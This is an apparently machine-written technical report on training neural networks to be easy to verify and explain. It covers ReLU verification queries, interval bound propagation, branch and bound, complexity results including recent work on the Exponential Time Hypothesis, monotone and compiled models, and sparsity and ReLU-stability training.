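# Training neural networks so that they are easy to verify and explain

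## What verification and explanation queries ask, and why they are slow

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function does well on a set of examples. Good results on those examples don't guarantee good results on other inputs. The best-known failure is the adversarial example, an input with changes too small for a person to notice that the network nevertheless gets wrong, often with high confidence. Such errors matter in a car or a flight controller, and for these uses researchers would like to replace testing with proof. In formal verification, they try to prove that a network behaves acceptably on every input in some set. In formal explainability, they look for the reasons behind a single decision and try to prove that those are the reasons.

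For ordinary networks, both kinds of proof often take too long to obtain. One response is to build faster proof programs. Another is verification-friendly training, which covers any choice of loss, weights or architecture that makes later questions about the network faster to answer. The changes needed depend on the questions and on which steps in answering them take the most time.

### Networks and verification queries

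Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Such a network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. In symbols, with $z_0$ as the input, layer $i$ computes

$$\hat z_i = W_i z_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(\hat z_i, 0).$$

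The last layer has no ReLU. It produces one score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the network. Each one is either on (output equals input) or off (output is zero), so once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a single linear function.

A verification query has the form "does the network's output satisfy this property for every input in this set?" Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, write it as a triple $\langle f, \mathcal C, \mathcal P\rangle$ of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. The query is whether

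$$\forall x \in \mathcal C:\; f(x) \in \mathcal P.$$

The standard case is local robustness. It is defined by an input $x$, such as a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and a radius $\varepsilon$. The set $\mathcal C$ contains every input whose features each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\mathcal P$ contains every output in which the original class still has the highest score. Equivalently, a verifier can minimise, over $\mathcal C$, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If that minimum is negative, an adversarial example exists. The verifier doesn't need to find the exact minimum, because establishing any lower bound above zero proves robustness.

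Testing individual inputs cannot replace verification. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and even if each pixel could only move up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, there would be $2^{784}$ images to test. Instead of trying them all, attack programs search selectively for images that the network misclassifies. Finding one shows that the network is not robust at that point, but a failed search could mean either that the network is robust or that the attack was weak.

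### Explanation queries

Someone refused a loan will probably care more about the reason than about robustness. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP give each input feature a score for its influence on the decision. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) object in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that these scores rest on sampling and local approximation, so they come with no guarantees. In this report, an explanation query has an answer that a program can check.

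The main example is the sufficient reason, a set of input features that guarantees the same prediction when held fixed, whatever the other features are. Refaeli and colleagues call it a sufficient explanation and let the other features vary only within a radius $\varepsilon$. Under this definition, a set $S$ of features is a sufficient reason for the prediction on $x$ if every input $z$ that agrees with $x$ on $S$ and lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets the same class as $x$.

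Checking a sufficient reason differs from checking local robustness only in that the features in $S$ are held fixed. It is therefore also a verification query, on a smaller set of inputs, and any verifier can do it. If $S$ is empty, the two queries are the same. Wherever the network is locally robust, then, the empty set is a sufficient reason, which is correct but useless as an explanation, so explanations need a radius large enough for the prediction to change.

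Explanations also need to be short. The set of all features is always sufficient, but it is uninformative. The usual method starts with all the features in $S$ and tries removing them one at a time, calling the verifier after each removal. If the smaller set is still sufficient, the feature stays out; if not, it is put back. One pass is enough, because a feature that was needed in a larger set is still needed after other features are removed. An input with $n$ features therefore takes $n$ verification queries.

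The result is subset-minimal, meaning that no feature in it is redundant, but it may not be the smallest sufficient reason. The order in which the procedure removes features determines which correct answer it finds. Suppose a model approves a loan if income is high, or if savings are high and there is no debt, and an applicant meets all three conditions. The procedure ends with savings and debt if it removes income first, but with income alone if it removes savings and debt first.

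Finding the smallest sufficient reason is much harder, because it in effect requires searching over sets of features and, for each set, over all inputs that share those features' values. Refaeli and colleagues cite a proof that the task is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for general networks. This puts it a level above the NP-complete problems discussed below, and in the worst case it takes exponentially many verification queries. For some restricted kinds of network, the number of queries is only proportional to the number of features.

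Computing an explanation takes many queries, and for an ordinary network even one query can be prohibitively slow. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) ran an exact verifier on a small MNIST network that had already been trained to resist attacks and that classified 99.17% of test images correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and a limit of one hour per image, the verifier proved robustness for 19 of the first 100 images. The average solve time was 2,970 seconds. At that rate, the 784 queries for one subset-minimal explanation would take 27 days. This is a rough figure, because explanation queries hold some pixels fixed and may well be easier. If a query runs out of time, the feature can be kept, which leaves the explanation valid but longer than necessary.

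### Interval arithmetic

The fastest way to answer a query is to compute a lower and an upper limit on every neuron's value over the whole input set. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this layer by layer, starting from the input, where feature $j$ lies in $[x_j - \varepsilon, x_j + \varepsilon]$. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, IBP uses the lower end of each incoming interval with a positive weight and the upper end of each with a negative weight. For the upper limit, it uses the opposite ends. A ReLU turns $[l, u]$ into $[\max(l,0), \max(u,0)]$. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

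The limits are always valid, but they can be loose, and a very small network shows why. Let the input $z$ lie in $[0,1]$. One neuron computes $z+2$, another computes $2-z$, and the output is their sum. Both neurons are positive throughout, so the ReLUs change nothing. The intervals are

$$z + 2 \in [2,3], \qquad 2 - z \in [1,2], \qquad \text{sum} \in [3,5].$$

Yet the sum is $(z+2)+(2-z) = 4$ for every $z$. The lower limit of 3 would need $z=0$ in one neuron and $z=1$ in the other. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each neuron but does not track that both depend on the same input.

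Suppose we want to prove that the output is at least 3.5. This is true, but the interval $[3,5]$ is too wide to prove it. If we split the input range in half, the neurons lie in $[2, 2.5]$ and $[1.5, 2]$ on $[0, 0.5]$, and in $[2.5, 3]$ and $[1, 1.5]$ on $[0.5, 1]$. The sum is in $[3.5, 4.5]$ on both halves, which proves the property. With $m$ equal pieces the interval becomes $[4 - 1/m,\, 4 + 1/m]$, so more work gives a tighter interval but never the exact answer. A method that tracks the neurons' formulas instead of their ranges gets 4 immediately.

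Loose bounds also carry over to later neurons. Suppose a third neuron subtracts 4.5 from the sum before its ReLU. The result is always $-0.5$, so the ReLU is always off, but the computed interval is $[-1.5, 0.5]$, which leaves its state undecided. Undecided ReLUs slow verification considerably, and deeper layers have more of them. In the third layer of their MNIST models, Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of undecided ReLUs by 128.5%. A tighter version, which uses more memory and training time, kept the overestimate below 36.8% in that layer and below 0.4% in the first two.

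### Branch and bound

A ReLU is stable on an input set if it is always on or always off there, and unstable otherwise. A verifier can replace a stable ReLU with the identity function if it is on, or with zero if it is off. If all ReLUs were stable, the network would be linear on the input set, and the verifier could answer the query quickly with a linear program (LP), which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. With $k$ unstable ReLUs, there are up to $2^k$ combinations of on and off, each with its own linear program. Ten unstable ReLUs give up to 1,024 cases, thirty give about a billion, and a hundred give about $10^{30}$, which would take some $4 \times 10^{16}$ years to check at a million cases per second. The number of unstable ReLUs therefore matters far more than the size of the network. Xiao and colleagues remark that a network of 1,000 ReLUs with 100 unstable is likely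 to be much easier to verify than one of 200 that are all unstable.

Exact verifiers try to avoid checking every case, most of them by using branch and bound. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. Compute bounds on every neuron, using linear approximations of the unstable ReLUs. If the bounds on the output already prove the property, stop.
2. If they do not, give a solver three sets of constraints: the allowed inputs, the approximated network, and the negation of the property. If no solution exists, the property holds, because the approximation includes everything the real network can do.
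3. If the solver finds a solution, run the real network on that input. If the network violates the property, the query is settled in the negative.
4. If the network behaves correctly there, the approximation was too coarse. Choose an unstable ReLU, split the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off, and start again on each.

Each split adds a constraint that tightens the bounds on later neurons, so one split may settle many other ReLUs. Branch and bound therefore often finishes after far fewer than $2^k$ cases, though this is not guaranteed. Much of the skill in writing a verifier lies in computing good bounds quickly and choosing which ReLU to split.

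Verifiers differ in the solver underneath. One family writes the query as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input $\hat z$ between $l$ and $u$, a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1 records whether it is on, and four inequalities define the output $z$ exactly:

$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge \hat z, \quad z \le u\,a, \quad z \le \hat z - l\,(1-a).$$

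The constraints force $z = \hat z$ when $a=1$ and $z=0$ when $a=0$. If $a$ can also take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which is fast to solve but only approximates the original. The approximation is better when $l$ and $u$ are close together, so tight bounds help even when they don't make a ReLU stable.

Another family of verifiers comes from logic. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a Boolean formula makes the formula true. It sets a variable and works out which other values this forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and records the combination that failed so as not to repeat it. The values in an ordinary network are numbers, not truth values, so these verifiers mostly use SMT solvers, which combine the logical search with arithmetic. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, is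 the best known. A SAT solver can handle networks with Boolean units directly.

All these verifiers are complete, meaning that they settle every query if given enough time. An incomplete verifier, such as a single pass of interval arithmetic, is fast but may fail to prove a property that is true, as it did with the output of at least 3.5. Neither kind claims to have proved a property that is false. In practice, researchers run complete verifiers with a time limit, so these can also leave queries unsettled. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs which the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness within the time limit. This is a lower limit on the share that are truly robust. Attacks give an upper limit, the empirical robust accuracy. When the gap between the two is wide, the network may be fragile or merely hard to verify, and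 one cannot tell which from these two numbers.

### How hard the problem is

Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that even an ingenious verifier could make all of this fast. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, as Xiao and colleagues recount, that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP can be translated into it. For verification, the proposed solution is an input that violates the property, so the NP-complete question is, strictly speaking, whether such an input exists. A program that answers this question also determines whether every input is safe, since every input is safe exactly when no violation exists.

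A short construction shows where the hardness comes from. The classic NP-complete problem is 3-SAT: given $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations, can all the clauses be true at once? Build a network with an input $x_i$ in $[0,1]$ for each variable. For each clause $j$ let $s_j$ be the sum of its three terms, writing $x_i$ for a variable and $1-x_i$ for its negation. Let the output be

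$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min(s_j, 1).$$

ReLUs can compute both parts, since $|t| = \max(t,0) + \max(-t,0)$ and $\min(s,1) = 1 - \max(1-s,0)$. The first sum reaches its maximum of $n/2$ only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second reaches $m$ only when the terms in every clause add up to at least 1, which for inputs of 0 and 1 means that every clause is true. Hence $F(x) < n/2 + m$ holds for all inputs exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. A network with one hidden layer of $2n+m$ ReLUs can compute $F$, so any method that can verify such networks can also solve 3-SAT.

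NP-completeness by itself does not fix how slow the worst case must be. For that, theorists long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that for some constant $c>0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. The hypothesis is false. OpenAI, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, announced the refutation on 26 October 2026. Anthropic, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published another a day later; an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October. Both companies have versions in the proof-checking language Lean. Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026): apart from a polynomial factor it is

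$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, but only just.

Any lower bound that assumed ETH therefore needs another argument, though, as Fortnow points out, it may still be true. In many cases, a slightly weaker bound follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) revisits. This hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ for any constant $\delta > 0$, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. The paper also gives a general rule for extending the bound to other problems. In the construction above, the number $N$ of ReLUs is proportional to $n+m$, so under this hypothesis the rule excludes exact verification in time $2^{N^{1-\delta}}$ for networks in general. ETH would have excluded anything faster than $2^{cN}$ for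 some constant $c$, but the difference between the two bounds would be hard to notice when running a verifier.

The new algorithms do not offer a faster verifier either. They apply to formulas with a fixed number of terms per clause, and Fortnow notes that they bring no improvement for NP problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating these into 3-SAT multiplies the variables. Encoding the arithmetic in a network query would presumably do the same. Even for 3-SAT, the gain begins only at impractically large sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reduces the threshold, but the "grid" algorithms it analyses still give no gain on general 3-SAT below about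 $2^{6000}$ variables.

Verification is NP-complete whether or not ETH is true. Whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms is the P versus NP question, which was still open when Fortnow reviewed it on 3 December 2026 in the Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*. Fortnow believes that they have none, but also says that P could differ from NP while solvers "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks, so verification may still be fast for a particular network, or for a class of networks that excludes the hard cases.

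### Changing the network as well as the verifier

People who want to prove something about a neural network can often choose which network to train. Usually, though, one team trains a network for accuracy, and a verifier is then run on the result. Xiao and colleagues proposed co-design, which means training the network to be easy to verify as well as robust. They aimed for sparse weights, which leave the solver fewer variables, and stable ReLUs, which leave it fewer cases. Since this approach doesn't change the verifier, later improvements in verifiers should add to the benefit.

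Liu and colleagues list three demands on a network made this way: it should be about as accurate as a conventionally trained one, withstand attacks better, and be easier for existing tools to verify. These demands can conflict. A network that gives every input the same class is perfectly robust and trivial to verify but useless, so a gain in verification speed means little without knowing the effect on accuracy. Co-design also differs from building a better verifier because it replaces the network. The verifier's proofs then apply to the replacement, not to the network that ordinary training would have produced.

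## Choosing the query, and which kinds of network make it provably easy

Anyone who wants a network that is easy to verify should first write down the query: the property, the inputs over which it must hold, the verifier, and the verifier's time limit. Changing any of these can change which kind of network is best.

### How the query affects the design

A bank that uses a network to decide on loans may want to show that small errors in one applicant's data cannot change the decision. This property is called local robustness. The input set is a small box around that applicant's data. Many ReLUs may be stable inside the box, and training for stable ReLUs can make verification much easier.

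The bank may also want to promise that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal if everything else stays the same. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives this as an example of a verification query. The query covers every possible applicant, and a ReLU that is stable near one applicant may well switch near another, so training for stability helps little. An architecture in which income can only raise the score is a better choice, because it guarantees the property without a verifier.

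A refused applicant might want the shortest list of facts that guarantees the refusal, called a smallest sufficient reason. A regulator might want to know what share of all possible applicants without savings would get a loan, which is a counting query. Branch and bound is poorly suited to counting because it stops once it has found one violation or ruled them all out.

Sometimes a small change to the input set matters more than the network. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, study networks whose hidden neurons output only +1 or −1. Can covering a rectangle of an image change its class? If each covered pixel can take its own value, the problem is NP-complete. If all covered pixels share one colour $c$, it takes only polynomial time. For a given position of the rectangle, neuron $k$ in the first layer receives $m_k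 c + q_k$, so it switches at most once as $c$ grows, at $c = -q_k/m_k$. Between neighbouring switching points nothing changes in the first layer, and therefore nothing changes in later layers either. With $N$ neurons in the first layer, it is enough to run the network at each switching point and once in each gap, at most $2N+1$ runs per position. (Goyal and Dutta skip all the gaps except the one below the first switching point. This misses neurons that switch off just above their switching point, but the extra runs repair the algorithm.)

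An explanation query must also state what happens to the features outside the sufficient reason. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, compare three options for ReLU networks:

- The other features take fixed baseline values, such as black pixels. Checking a proposed reason takes one run of the network, and finding the smallest is NP-complete.
- The other features take any values within a radius. Finding the smallest reason is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete.
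- The other features are random, and the class must stay the same with a given probability. Finding the smallest reason is hard for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, a class that allows a counting problem at each step.

Accepting a reason that is only nearly the smallest doesn't make the problem much easier. With $n$ features that can take any values within a radius, finding a reason within a factor of $n^{1/2-\delta}$ of the smallest size is still $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, for any $\delta > 0$. Bassan and colleagues therefore train the network to output a reason along with each prediction. Producing a reason then takes little compute, but training against attacks doesn't prove that the reasons are sufficient, so a verifier would still have to check them.

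### Provably easy and usually fast

Restricting the kind of network can make a query provably easy, meaning that some algorithm answers it in polynomial time for every network of that kind. Or it can leave the worst case hard but make the query usually fast to answer on the networks that people actually train. Binarized networks are an example of the second. The verifier in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) takes much less time on them than a state-of-the-art verifier takes on equivalent full-precision networks. But Goyal and Dutta prove that deciding whether any input produces a given output is NP-complete for binarized networks too.

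A polynomial-time guarantee still holds after the network is retrained, but benchmark times are a guide only if the new queries resemble the old ones.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit. Only unstable ReLUs multiply the cases to check, so the guarantee extends to any individual query whose number of unstable ReLUs stays within such a limit. Training can lower this number on average, but it does not guarantee a low number for a new input.

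### Three kinds of model compared

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out which queries are provably easy for three kinds of model that take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. The first is a perceptron, a single neuron that answers yes if the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a bias, is at least zero. The second is a free binary decision diagram, a flow chart of questions about single features in which no path repeats a question. Decision trees are a special case of these diagrams. The third is a multilayer perceptron, which here means a ReLU network.

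Minimum change is the question of whether flipping at most $k$ features can change the answer. Minimum sufficient reason is the question of whether some sufficient reason has at most $k$ features. Counting completions means fixing some features and counting how many settings of the rest make the answer yes.

| Query | Perceptron | Free binary decision diagram | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
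| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Checking a given sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | polynomial | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete problem with the yes and no answers swapped, so a single counterexample proves that the answer is no. #P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

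No query in the table is easy for multilayer perceptrons, but neither of the simpler models is best for every query. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which are often considered easy to read. Counting is hard for perceptrons, but only if the weights have many digits. With small integer weights, one can go through the features one at a time and record how many settings lead to each running total. If the absolute values of the weights add up to $W$, there are at most $W+1$ totals to track, so the work for $n$ features is proportional to $nW$. Counting stays #P-complete for multilayer perceptrons even when the weights are small.

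Combining models that are easy to analyze can produce one that is hard to analyze. Audemard and colleagues examined nine explanation and verification queries, including the income query and the search for one subset-minimal sufficient reason. All nine can be answered in polynomial time for decision trees, but unless P equals NP, none can for random forests, which are majority votes among decision trees, or for binarized networks.

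### Why minimum change is easy for a perceptron and hard for a network

A perceptron with weights $(3, -5, -2)$ and bias 5 receives the input $(1, 0, 1)$. The total is $3 - 2 + 5 = 6$, so the answer is yes. Changing the answer requires a total below zero.

1. For each feature, work out how much flipping it lowers the total. Here the first feature lowers it by 3 and the second by 5, while the third raises it by 2.
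2. Sort the features by this amount and ignore those that raise the total.
3. Flip them in order until the answer changes. The total goes from 6 to 1 and then to −2, so the minimum change is two features.

This is optimal because each flip has the same effect whatever the other features are. The $k$ largest reductions therefore give the lowest total that any $k$ flips can reach, so if that total is not low enough, no other choice of $k$ features will work.

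In a network with a hidden layer, the effect of one flip can depend on another. Barceló and colleagues use this to translate vertex cover, an NP-complete problem, into minimum change. Vertex cover is the problem of finding at most $k$ nodes in a graph that together touch every edge. A compact version of their construction follows.

1. Give the network one feature $x_u$ for each node $u$, with 1 meaning that we have chosen the node.
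2. For each edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, add the neuron $\max(1 - x_u - x_v, 0)$. It equals 1 if we have chosen neither end, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up these neurons and let the network answer yes if the sum is zero, that is, if the chosen nodes touch every edge.
4. Start from the input with no nodes chosen. If the graph has any edges, the answer is no.

Changing the answer with at most $k$ flips now means finding a vertex cover of at most $k$ nodes. A polynomial-time algorithm for minimum change would therefore solve vertex cover, and so every problem in NP, in polynomial time. Sorting the features no longer works, because choosing $u$ doesn't help with an edge whose other end we have already chosen.

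### Sparse and binary weights are not enough

The vertex-cover network has one hidden layer, each of its ReLUs has only two inputs with nonzero weight, and all its weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1. So for minimum change, a network can be shallow, sparse and almost binary and still be hard. The same is true of verification queries on real-valued inputs. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer and for networks with very few different weights. Their construction for one hidden layer is essentially the 3-SAT network of the previous section. In the extended version of 2022, Sälzer and Lange prove separately that verification remains NP-hard under each of these restrictions:

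- The network has a single hidden layer and a single output.
- Every neuron has at most two incoming weights that are not zero.
- All weights and biases are $-c$, 0 or $d$, for any chosen positive numbers $c$ and $d$.
- All weights and biases are $-c$ or $c$, provided that the query can link inputs to one another, for instance by requiring one to be the negative of another.

They also repaired an error in Katz and colleagues' original proof of NP-completeness, though the theorem was correct. The proof used a small network meant to accept only inputs near 0 or 1, but the network also accepted everything in between.

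Sparsity and binarization can still make verification much faster, but they do not by themselves make it provably easy. Depth has some effect in a finer analysis. Barceló and colleagues treat the number of flips $k$ as small and limit the number of digits in the weights. Minimum change is then strictly easier for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36, under an assumption from complexity theory that is stronger than P ≠ NP.

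### Monotone classifiers

Restricting how features affect the output can help more than restricting the number or precision of the weights. A classifier is monotone if raising any feature, with the others unchanged, never lowers the class. Forbidding negative weights is one way to make a ReLU network monotone. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) shows that the usual procedure of removing features one by one needs no verifier when the classifier is monotone. Two runs of the classifier are enough to test a set of free features, one with all of them at their lowest values and one with all of them at their highest. Any other values for the free features give a class between these two, so if the two classes agree, the remaining features are a sufficient reason.

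Their example is a classifier for student grades. The score is the larger of $0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H$ and $R$, where $Q$, $X$, $H$ and $R$ are marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional project. A score of 9 or more earns an A. A student with marks $(10, 10, 5, 0)$ scores 9.5.

1. Free the quiz mark. At 0, the score is 6.5, a C, so the quiz stays in the explanation.
2. Free the exam mark. At 0, the score is 3.5, an E, so the exam stays too.
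3. Free the homework mark. At 0, the score is 9, still an A, so the homework drops out.
4. Free the project mark as well. The lowest score is still 9 and the highest is 10, so the project drops out.

The quiz and exam marks therefore guarantee the A, and the procedure took two runs per feature. On a model of bankruptcy risk, the algorithm needed 24 runs for an explanation, while Anchor, a popular heuristic tool, needed 1,217. Anchor's explanation was not sufficient for 64.1% of the inputs. Checking the local robustness of a monotone classifier takes two runs, at the lowest and highest corners of the box around the input.

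Some queries remain hard for monotone networks. Minimum change is still NP-hard, because the vertex-cover network is monotone, since choosing another node never uncovers an edge. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also NP-hard, because for the input with every node chosen, a set of features is sufficient exactly when its nodes form a vertex cover.

Listing explanations is another task that is hard in theory but was fast in practice. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a monotone classifier with $N$ features has more than $N/2$ subset-minimal sufficient reasons for a prediction. Their SAT-based program still listed all of these reasons for every input they tried, along with the smallest changes that could alter the class. For a neural network made monotone, this took 105.92 seconds per input on average, of which 105.90 were spent running the classifier.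 That part of the work has a polynomial guarantee, but it took long because each run of this classifier was slow.

### Compiling a network into a circuit

Another option is to translate a trained network into an equivalent model that makes many queries easy. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) does this for networks whose inputs and neuron outputs are all 0 or 1. Such a network is equivalent to a logic circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs. Checking whether a general circuit can output true is NP-complete, but it becomes easy if the circuit's structure meets two conditions.

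Decomposability means that the parts feeding into an AND never share a variable. One can then satisfy each part separately, so finding an input that makes the circuit true takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Determinism means that at most one part feeding into an OR is true for any given input. If a circuit has both properties, one can make all parts of each OR mention the same variables, then count the inputs that make the circuit true by multiplying the parts' counts at each AND and adding them at each OR.

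For example, take a neuron that outputs 1 if $1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \ge 0.52$. An equivalent circuit is

$$\bigl(\lnot C \land (A \lor (\lnot A \land B))\bigr) \lor (C \land A \land B).$$

When $C$ is 0, the neuron outputs 1 for the two settings with $A$ on and the one with only $B$ on. When $C$ is 1, it outputs 1 for one setting. It therefore outputs 1 for four of the eight inputs.

Translation is now the hard step. Compiling even one neuron is NP-hard in general, but if its weights and threshold are integers whose absolute values sum to $W$, compiling a neuron with $n$ inputs takes time proportional to $nW$. Joining the neurons' circuits can make the result grow exponentially. Compilation is worthwhile if it succeeds and there are many queries to answer.

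Shi and colleagues compiled a small convolutional network into a circuit of 5,900 nodes. The network distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, and it was right on 98.74% of test images. For one image of a zero, three white pixels were a sufficient reason, meaning that the network would answer zero whatever the other 253 pixels were. The researchers filled in those 253 pixels to make an image that looked like a one but that the network still called a zero. They also used the circuit to find pixels that never affect the output. A bank could use the same test to prove that its network ignores an applicant's sex, though other features might still act as proxies for it.

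Counting made it possible to compare two networks over every possible input, which no set of local queries could do. The networks, trained to tell ones from twos, had similar accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. But averaged over all $2^{256}$ possible images, it took 11.77 pixel flips to change the first network's answer and only 3.62 to change the second's. Nearly all of these images are noise, and on real test images the averages were closer, at 4.47 and 2.61, so the choice of input set matters here too.

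These networks were small, and more precise weights made them harder to compile. For a single neuron with 256 inputs, two digits per weight were enough for 98.6% accuracy on zeros and ones, but the compiled size grew exponentially with the number of digits. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

### From query to design

The table below lists designs that come with a guarantee. One is the additive network, which computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results. Refaeli and colleagues report that finding a smallest sufficient reason for such a network takes a number of verification queries proportional to the number of features. They also prove that the problem becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again if the functions can combine even a fixed number of features, so it then has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

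| Query | Designs with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| Local robustness of one input | Monotone network; any ReLU network with very few unstable ReLUs around that input |
| Raising a feature never hurts, for all inputs | Network that is monotone in that feature by construction; decision tree |
| A feature never matters, for all inputs | Network without that feature as an input; compiled circuit |
| One subset-minimal sufficient reason | Monotone network; decision tree; perceptron |
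| Smallest sufficient reason | Perceptron; additive network, if its verification queries are fast |
| Fewest features to change | Perceptron; decision tree; compiled circuit |
| Number of inputs with a given answer | Decision tree; compiled circuit; perceptron with small whole-number weights |

If none of these designs is accurate enough for the task, developers can instead train a more flexible network so that the chosen verifier finishes most queries within the time limit, and report the share it settles.

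## Adding weight sparsity and ReLU stability to training

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues showed that a few additions to ordinary training can make a small image classifier thousands of times faster to verify. They checked local robustness with a complete verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming. Such a verifier has fewer variables to handle when weights are sparse and fewer cases to check when ReLUs are stable.

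### From adversarial training to sparse weights

The method starts with adversarial training. For each training image, an attack program searches the box of radius $\varepsilon$ for a version that the network gets wrong, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to classify that version correctly. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the pixels a little in the direction that increases the error and clips them back into the box. Xiao and colleagues raised the radius gradually from 0.01 to its full value over the first half of training.

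Adversarial training already makes weights somewhat sparser. If a neuron computes $\sum_j w_j x_j + b$, the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes its value by $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$, so resisting attacks means keeping that sum small. But this did not make the weights sparse enough for the verifier, so Xiao and colleagues added four steps.

1. **ℓ1 regularization.** Add the sum of the absolute values of all weights, multiplied by a small constant, to the training loss. This pushes many weights towards zero. The constant was 0.00002, the largest value that did not hurt accuracy.
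2. **Pruning of small weights.** Set every weight below 0.001 in absolute value to zero.
3. **Pruning of ReLUs.** Count how many training images switch each ReLU on. If fewer than 10% do, replace the ReLU with zero. If fewer than 10% leave it off, replace it with the identity function.
4. **The stability loss.** Add a term to the training loss that penalises unstable ReLUs.

The table gives the results on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Each row includes the steps from the rows above it. Build time is how long the verifier takes to compute bounds on the ReLUs and set up the problem for one image, and solve time is how long it then takes to answer the query.

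| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Build time | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 regularization | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 79 s | 22.0 s |
| + pruning of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 19 s | 11.7 s |
| + pruning of ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 9.6 s | 6.4 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 5.0 s | 0.49 s |

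The first row repeats the earlier result for 100 images with a one-hour limit, so it is not quite comparable with the other rows, which cover all 10,000 test images with a 120-second limit.

Pruning small weights hardly changed the number of unstable ReLUs, but it halved the solve time and cut the build time by three quarters. Sparsity therefore helps this verifier even when the number of cases stays nearly the same. The ℓ1 penalty also removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs, presumably because smaller weights give narrower intervals.

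The average solve time counts each image that timed out as 120 seconds. In the fourth row, the 2.9% of images that timed out account for more than half of the average. Adding the stability loss cut the average solve time by a factor of 13, partly because it removed nearly all of these timeouts. Total time, including build time, fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds per image, a factor of about three.

### How the stability loss works

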